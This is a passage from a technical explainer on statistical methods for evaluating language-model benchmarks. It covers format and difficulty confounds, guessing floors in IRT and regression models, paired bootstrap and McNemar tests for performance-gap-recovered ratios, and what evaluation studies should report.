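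*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this idea to other test conditions, such as whether search is available. It runs the same prompts under each combination of conditions, and its statistical model gives every prompt its own baseline. Without this baseline, the analysis would treat several failures on one hard prompt as independent.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in several languages and assumes that each question is equally hard in all of them. It compares a model's log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong) on the same question in two languages, so the question's difficulty cancels out.

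The same calculation would work less well for answer formats, because guessing helps more on hard questions. Under the know-or-guess model, offering four answer options raises an 80% chance of success to 85%, an increase of 0.35 on the log-odds scale. It raises a 20% chance to 40%, an increase of 0.98. The analysis therefore needs a term for guessing.

### Adding a format term to a statistical model

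A logistic regression can estimate the effects of difficulty and format together:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × hard + d × free + e × hard × free

Here "hard" is 1 for a hard item and 0 for an easy one, and "free" is 1 for free response and 0 for multiple choice. The coefficient *e* measures how much the effect of difficulty differs between the two formats.

For the 800-item benchmark, *b* is −1.35, *d* is −0.81 and *e* is −0.04. The gap was 10 percentage points larger in free response, but on this scale the two gaps are almost equal. The 10-point difference was also uncertain. Its standard error was 7.5 points and would still be 6.0 points with 200 items in each cell, so comparing the gap between formats takes many more items than only measuring the gap.

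An IRT model can include guessing as well. Some IRT models calculate an item's difficulty from its features, traditionally the mental operations that it requires, an approach for which *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* cites Fischer (1973) and Janssen and colleagues (2004). Adding format as one of these features to the three-parameter version gives

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − β − δ))

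where *c* is the guessing floor for the item's format and δ is the extra difficulty of that format. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) sets the floor according to the task in this way. It analyses two tasks from the Duolingo English Test. The floor is 0 when test-takers type the missing letters of a word, and above 0 when they have to recognise an invented word as fake.

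Estimating a separate floor for each item is riskier. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) did this for MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages. The resulting estimates of the discrimination parameter *a* hardly agreed between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.10. The guessing term may have absorbed information that belonged to the other estimates. A single floor for each format avoids this, but it is wrong for any model whose effective guessing rate differs from that floor.

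NIST recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It found that regression models with a separate term for each question gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, provided the model suited the data.

### What if the two groups share no format?

Suppose every easy item is yes/no and every hard item is free response, and a model scores 90% on the easy items and 50% on the hard ones. In a regression, "hard" and "free response" have the same value for every item. The scores would be the same whether difficulty caused all 40 points of the gap, format caused all 40, or difficulty lowered scores by 50 and the free-response format raised them by 10. Testing more models, or more items of these two kinds, would not help. Reweighting fails too, because the benchmark has no hard yes/no items.

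Correcting for chance lowers the easy score to 80% and the gap to 30 points. An IRT model with a fixed guessing floor makes a similar correction. But both methods count the rest of the gap as difficulty, and the data cannot test whether that is right.

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) sorts text-completion questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, into difficulty levels by the number of blanks. Questions with one blank have five options. Questions with two or three blanks have three options for each blank, and test-takers must fill every blank correctly. Someone guessing at random would therefore be right about 20% of the time with one blank, 11% with two and 4% with three. The paper found no clear fall in language models' scores as difficulty increased, which suggests that neither difficulty nor format had a large effect on them. If scores had fallen, the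 results could not have shown whether difficulty or format was responsible.

A study in this position needs separate evidence about the effect of format. The researchers could, for example, convert a random sample of the hard free-response items to yes/no. If this raised the model's score on them by 15 to 25 points, difficulty would account for the remaining 15 to 25 points of the 40-point gap.

### Calculating an interval for PGR

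The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if the test had used other items of the same kind. For PGR, the procedure has to keep the three models' answers to each item together:

1. Make a table with one row for each item, showing whether the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling got it right.
2. Draw rows at random until there are as many as in the original table, putting each row back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
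3. Calculate the three scores and PGR from these rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 values of PGR and remove the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining values span the 95% interval.

Suppose the three models answer 500 hard items as follows.

| Models that get the item right | Items |
|---|---|
| All three | 200 |
| Student and ceiling | 60 |
| Ceiling only | 60 |
| Supervisor and ceiling | 20 |
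| Supervisor and student | 10 |
| Supervisor only | 10 |
| Student only | 10 |
| None | 130 |

The supervisor gets 240 items right, the student 280 and the ceiling 340, so PGR is 40/100 = 0.40. One resample might contain 246, 279 and 338 correct answers, which gives 33/92 = 0.36. The 95% interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.56. The models tend to miss the same items. Resampling each model's answers separately would discard that overlap and widen the interval to about 0.11 to 0.67.

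*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing to compare two systems, resampling the tasks 10,000 times. *TEMPER* (2026) adds McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two models differ. In the example, the student alone is right on 70 items and the supervisor alone on 30. The test statistic is (70 − 30)²/(70 + 30) = 16, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The student is therefore clearly better than its supervisor, even though the size of PGR is uncertain.

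If several items come from one question, as when a multiple-choice question is split into four yes/no items, researchers should draw whole questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same item can be more than three times the usual ones.

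#### When the bootstrap is unreliable

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using either the bootstrap or the usual normal approximation on small tests. In simulations with 3 to 100 items, neither method reliably reached its stated coverage on the smaller tests, while Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals, a standard alternative for proportions, did. One reason the bootstrap fails is that if a model gets all 20 items in a group right, so does every resample, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Wilson intervals apply to a single score and not to PGR, so a study with few items could report them for the three scores used to calculate PGR.

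A small gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling also makes a ratio that divides by it unstable. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, one ratio showed an intervention reducing an unwanted effect by 75%, with a 90% interval from about −90% to 256%. Intervals this wide can arise when the denominator comes close to zero in some resamples. The study therefore relies mainly on differences in percentage points.

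*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) follows a stricter rule and reports a ratio only if the interval for its denominator excludes zero. In the PGR example, the denominator is 20 points with an interval of about 16 to 24, so the ratio passes. If a PGR fails, researchers can still report the student's gain in points.

The bootstrap over items leaves out other sources of variation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that its intervals do not cover how the results would change with other models, datasets or kinds of prompt. Retraining the student could also change its score, so a study should repeat the training and resample runs as well as items.

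### What should a study report?

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) tells evaluators to measure the components of an ability separately, or in a way that does not confound the result. It does not cover how to interpret results. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and builds on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

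The guide also says that grading should always be the same for all models, but prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. In a crossed design, this could justify different instructions for multiple choice and free response, as long as the researchers develop the instructions on separate items.

A study that compares easy and hard items should report:

- The number of items in each format at each difficulty level, including the number of options. Readers can then see whether the groups share a format and reweight the results themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends documenting intended difficulty, item format and grading when choosing a benchmark.
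- The theoretical and measured floors for each group, because they can differ. Shepard notes that a measured floor can be below the chance baseline if researchers have already removed the questions a model can answer without the relevant text.
- The share of invalid answers for each model in each group. If a model gets 60 of 100 items right and gives 20 unreadable answers, it scores 60% if the grader marks these wrong and 75% if the grader drops them.
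- The three scores behind every PGR, because a ratio can change when only its denominator does. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) compares two recovery ratios of 0.37 and 0.22. The accuracies behind them are 20.8% and 19.2%, so most of the difference comes from the denominators.
- A 95% interval for PGR and another for its denominator. The first shows how precise the ratio is, and the second shows whether the gap is large enough for a ratio to be meaningful. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends reporting the differences between pairs of models with their standard errors.
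- The results under a second scoring rule, such as partial credit alongside exact match, or a different automatic checker. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the scoring rule as well as on the models.
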